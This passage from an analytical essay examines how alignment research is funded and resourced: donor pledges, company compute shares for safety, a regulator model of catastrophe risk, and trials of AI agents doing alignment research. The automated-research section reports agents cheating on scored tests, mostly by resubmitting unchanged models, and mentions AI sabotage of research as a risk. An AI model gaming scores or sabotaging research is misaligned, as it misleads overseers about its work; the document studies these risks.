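None of these pledges reserves a fixed amount for alignment research. Much of the money may go to other causes, and some may sit for years in donor-advised funds, which let people donate now and choose the recipients later.

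The size of the donations also changes with the share price, which closed at $97.17 on the first day and $87.64 two trading days later. The first two sources were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and about $144 billion at $87.64. The $12 billion difference is about twelve times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026.

The listing does make it easier for donors to reduce the risk, because they can now sell shares on the open market. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Those who want to fund alignment could sell some shares as soon as the rules allow and put the money for several years of promised grants into safer investments. They would miss further gains if the shares kept rising, but the organisations they support could keep their researchers through a crash.

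Government money offers another form of protection, since taxes depend less on a few companies. But the Alignment Project is only partly protected, because OpenAI supplied about a fifth of its £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support it.

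## How AI companies divide staff, computing power and automated research

A grantmaker who loses faith in an agenda usually has to wait for its grants to end, but a manager at an AI company can move people to other work straight away. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this when it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. Moving quickly saves time if the evidence against an agenda is good, but if it is misleading, a whole company can abandon a good direction at once. Separate funders would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

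A company's safety researchers also compete with their colleagues for computing power. The company can use the same chips to run safety experiments, train a stronger model or answer customers' questions. In a stock market filing quoted by Gan (2026) in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand for it has historically exceeded supply. A company that runs a large safety experiment therefore gives up whatever it would otherwise have earned or learned from those chips, whereas a foundation's alignment budget doesn't have to compete with a product launch.

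Resolution's founders think someone could join a company with a promise of freedom to pursue an unusual approach and still find it hard to resist urgent work on current systems. This is one of their reasons for staying independent.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Outsiders can read a foundation's list of grants but see little of how a company divides its resources. Some of the best figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development used about 12%.

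The 6% figure is rough because it relies on best-effort labels for a single week. It also leaves out the computing power used to serve customers. Gan calculates from the filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. If they used 27% and research used all the rest, safety's share of the total would be about 4.4%.

But computing power is a poor measure of effort. Anthropic warns that safety research usually needs less of it than training a frontier model does, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the average safety researcher used a third as much computing power as the average researcher elsewhere in the company, a 6% share of computing power would correspond to about 16% of the research staff. None of the leading companies appears to publish how it divides its staff.

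The disclosed share also doesn't show which agendas a company supports. A company that spent its whole 6% on training models to refuse harmful requests would report the same number as one that spread it over five agendas.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI started a "superalignment" team to work out how to align systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never gave it close to 20%.

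The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company had set aside a fifth of that amount and its total had doubled every year, the team's share would have fallen to 1.25% of the total after four years.

Later commitments have been vaguer about resources. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord promising to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. Gan points out that the accord does not specify how much computing power should go to safety research.

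Some researchers want AI companies to publish accounts of how they use their computing power, in a form that outsiders can check. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) proposes regular reports from each company, verified by independent auditors. Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that each company log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable, and publish the totals. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

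Jobs are harder to classify than to count. Training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful, so a company could call it either safety research or product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let companies disguise capabilities research as something else. That makes sense for their purpose of slowing AI development, but anyone who used the same accounts to measure safety research would underestimate it.

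### A model of how much safety research to do

Gan's model is about where a company should find more computing power for safety. A regulator controls how a single company divides its computing power between three uses:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share for capabilities research, s for safety research and i for customers. The regulator tries to minimise the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, within two limits. Customers can lose no more than a fixed amount of service, and no stage of AI progress can arrive more than 12 months late.

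Danger comes both from the time AI spends at each level of capability and from the process of making it more capable. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

danger per month = (danger at the current level + danger from current progress) × e^(−S)

In the main example, the company starts by using 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for serving customers. The company takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts, and the chance of a catastrophe on the way is 75%.

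Suppose customers give up about a fifth of their computing power. Because each additional chip is worth less to them than the last, they lose only 11.5% of the value they get from the service. Safety's share rises from 5% to 14.8%, and by the end of the 18 months the danger per month is 43% lower than it would have been. The overall chance of a catastrophe falls to 58%, or to 51% if the company does more of the safety research early, because the knowledge can then protect against more of the later danger.

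The regulator could instead take computing power from capabilities research. This gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous stage, but it also delays the end of capabilities research, when its chips become available for other uses. Gan finds that slowing capabilities research is better than taking computing power from customers if customers would have less than 63.5% of the computing power after capabilities research ends. If customers could use all the freed chips, their share would rise from 35% to 95%, so they would lose a lot from a delay and it would be better to take computing power from them now. If they had no use for the extra chips, their share would only return to 45%, and it would be better to slow capabilities research.

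That threshold rises to 240% if the value of extra service diminishes faster, which means that slowing capabilities research is always better, and falls to 43% if it diminishes more slowly. Slowing capabilities research is also always better if it already takes more than 64% of computing power. Gan applies this to Anthropic, which spent at least 73% of its computing budget on things other than serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, and concludes that the company should slow capabilities research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the share spent on capabilities research could be below 64%.

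The model can't show how well safety research works, because Gan assumes the answer. Gan takes the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. To set the productivity of safety research, Gan uses a guess from the same example, interpreting it to mean that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. The main example also assumes that knowledge gained from weaker systems is just as useful for stronger ones. Relaxing this assumption barely changes which fixed split Gan prefers, but can leave the risk much higher.

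The regulator chooses how much safety research to do but not which agendas to pursue. In the main example, safety's share can't fall below 5%. All safety research adds to the same stock of knowledge, so the model ignores the chance that a whole agenda fails. Suppose all the research in the 14.8% plan depends on one assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. The company gains twice as much knowledge as planned if the assumption is true and none if it is false. The average gain in knowledge is the same as in the original plan, but the average danger per month at the end is about four times as high. Choosing agendas badly could therefore cancel out the benefit of a much larger safety budget.

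### AI agents as alignment researchers

Companies can now give some alignment research to AI agents. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten problems that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. The experiment worked like this:

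1. Four agents surveyed earlier research on the problem.
2. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model.
4. The agents used each approved method to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. The models had roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
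5. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests. A method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero overall, and one that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.
6. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the trained models behaved better in almost all of the team's longer simulated conversations.

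For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

This result shows that the agents could make many attempts, but not that they had better ideas. The researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed or improve them, and they supplied only about four for each problem, while the agents tried about 150. If human and AI ideas were equally good and equally varied, the agents' best idea would still beat the researchers' best about 97% of the time, and the agents would win on all seven problems about 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as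 a direct comparison.

The team also ran the agents 30 times with a human idea as the starting point and 30 times without one. The results were similar, which suggests that the agents didn't need human direction on these problems. But the agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try, so this was a weak test of whether sustained human guidance would help.

A more realistic trial used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The score covers only the same ten problems. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks, and they acknowledge that the results may not apply to research that is hard to judge.

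### More attempts at measurable problems

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips that trained the models or the other agents. That pays for about 150 attempts, while a single human idea could cost $1,200. When attempts are this cheap, a company can afford to test ideas that probably won't work.

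Automation saves much less on a research project when people still have to check the results, even if it makes every other part of the project twenty times cheaper.

| Share of the original cost spent on checking | New cost, as a share of the old | Attempts for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 17 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 7 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 2 |

A sycophancy benchmark is like the first row, because a program can score each attempt. A new theory of agency is more like the last row, because someone has to work out whether it makes sense and applies to real systems. A manager who compares results per dollar will have a new reason to favour measurable problems, on top of the pull towards visible progress that Wentworth describes.

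But diminishing returns are a reason for people to move the other way. If agents have already tried 150 ways to reduce sycophancy, a person who suggests another will probably add little. That person could do more by working on a problem that agents can't score, or by building a good test so that agents can start on it. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

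More attempts don't necessarily bring more variety. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, from an influential earlier paper. Giving five agents different human ideas to start from didn't improve the results. When the team required two more agents to propose more novel methods, the winning method worked much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy in the simulated conversations. Without a novelty requirement, a company could run thousands of experiments and still test only a few distinct approaches.

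When attempts are easy to run, lucky results also become more common. The team caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a higher score. A search without cheating has a milder version of the same problem, because the best of 150 noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. The unseen test helps correct for this, but many alignment problems don't have one.

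Automation may also speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though the estimate relies on ratings by Claude models. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder alignment failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. If so, alignment research could fall behind even at a company that keeps safety's share of computing power constant.

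Bowkis and colleagues distinguish three ways automated alignment could fail. The AI could sabotage the research, the research could fail to find a solution, or the research could produce a convincing answer with serious errors that nobody notices. Undetected errors are especially bad for allocation because a company that wrongly thinks it has a solution will stop looking, while one that knows it has none can try another agenda.

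### Can theory help to choose between directions?

Resolution's founders think theory can help catch such errors. They want to automate both mathematics and experiments, so that each can rule out ideas that the other wouldn't. For example, a game-theory argument might show that honesty is the best strategy in a debate between two AI systems. But if learning theory showed that ordinary training would never lead the systems to that strategy, there would be little point in running thousands of experiments with that version of debate.

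In the pilot example, only 16% of the directions that passed were good. If those directions also had to pass a second, theoretical check that was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, 39% of the ones left would be good. People would then have about 63 directions to examine out of every 1,000 that agents proposed, instead of 225.

A theoretical check adds nothing to an experimental one if both fail in the same cases. This could happen if both rely on the assumption that future systems will learn in the same way as today's. Theory is therefore most useful when its assumptions differ from those behind the experiments.

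Another objection is that a correct proof may have little to do with real AI systems. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of a model that a company is about to release. The founders accept that their theories will be highly simplified and don't plan to prove guarantees for neural networks. They also say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Agents could then produce many correct proofs, because proofs are easy to count, but few that matter for safety, which is the same problem that automated experiments have.

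Someone still has to decide which theorems are worth proving, and TASTE suggests that current models are poor at judging safety proposals. Resolution plans to bring together experienced researchers, record how they make these decisions, and use the data to improve the models' judgement. Nobody knows whether this will work. The founders have an interest in making theory sound useful because they are raising money for it, but they also say they are not confident that automation will succeed in time.

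Chen and colleagues' agents made progress without new theory, but they had tests that could quickly show whether a method worked. Resolution's argument is stronger for problems without such tests, such as whether a system that behaves well under supervision will still do so when nobody can check its work.

The founders also worry that their own researchers could converge on the same few approaches, as they think has happened at the companies. They plan to give a handful of research directors substantial control over their own areas, including hiring, though all will report to Irving. This will protect variety only if directors whose work can't produce quick scores still get enough computing power to continue.
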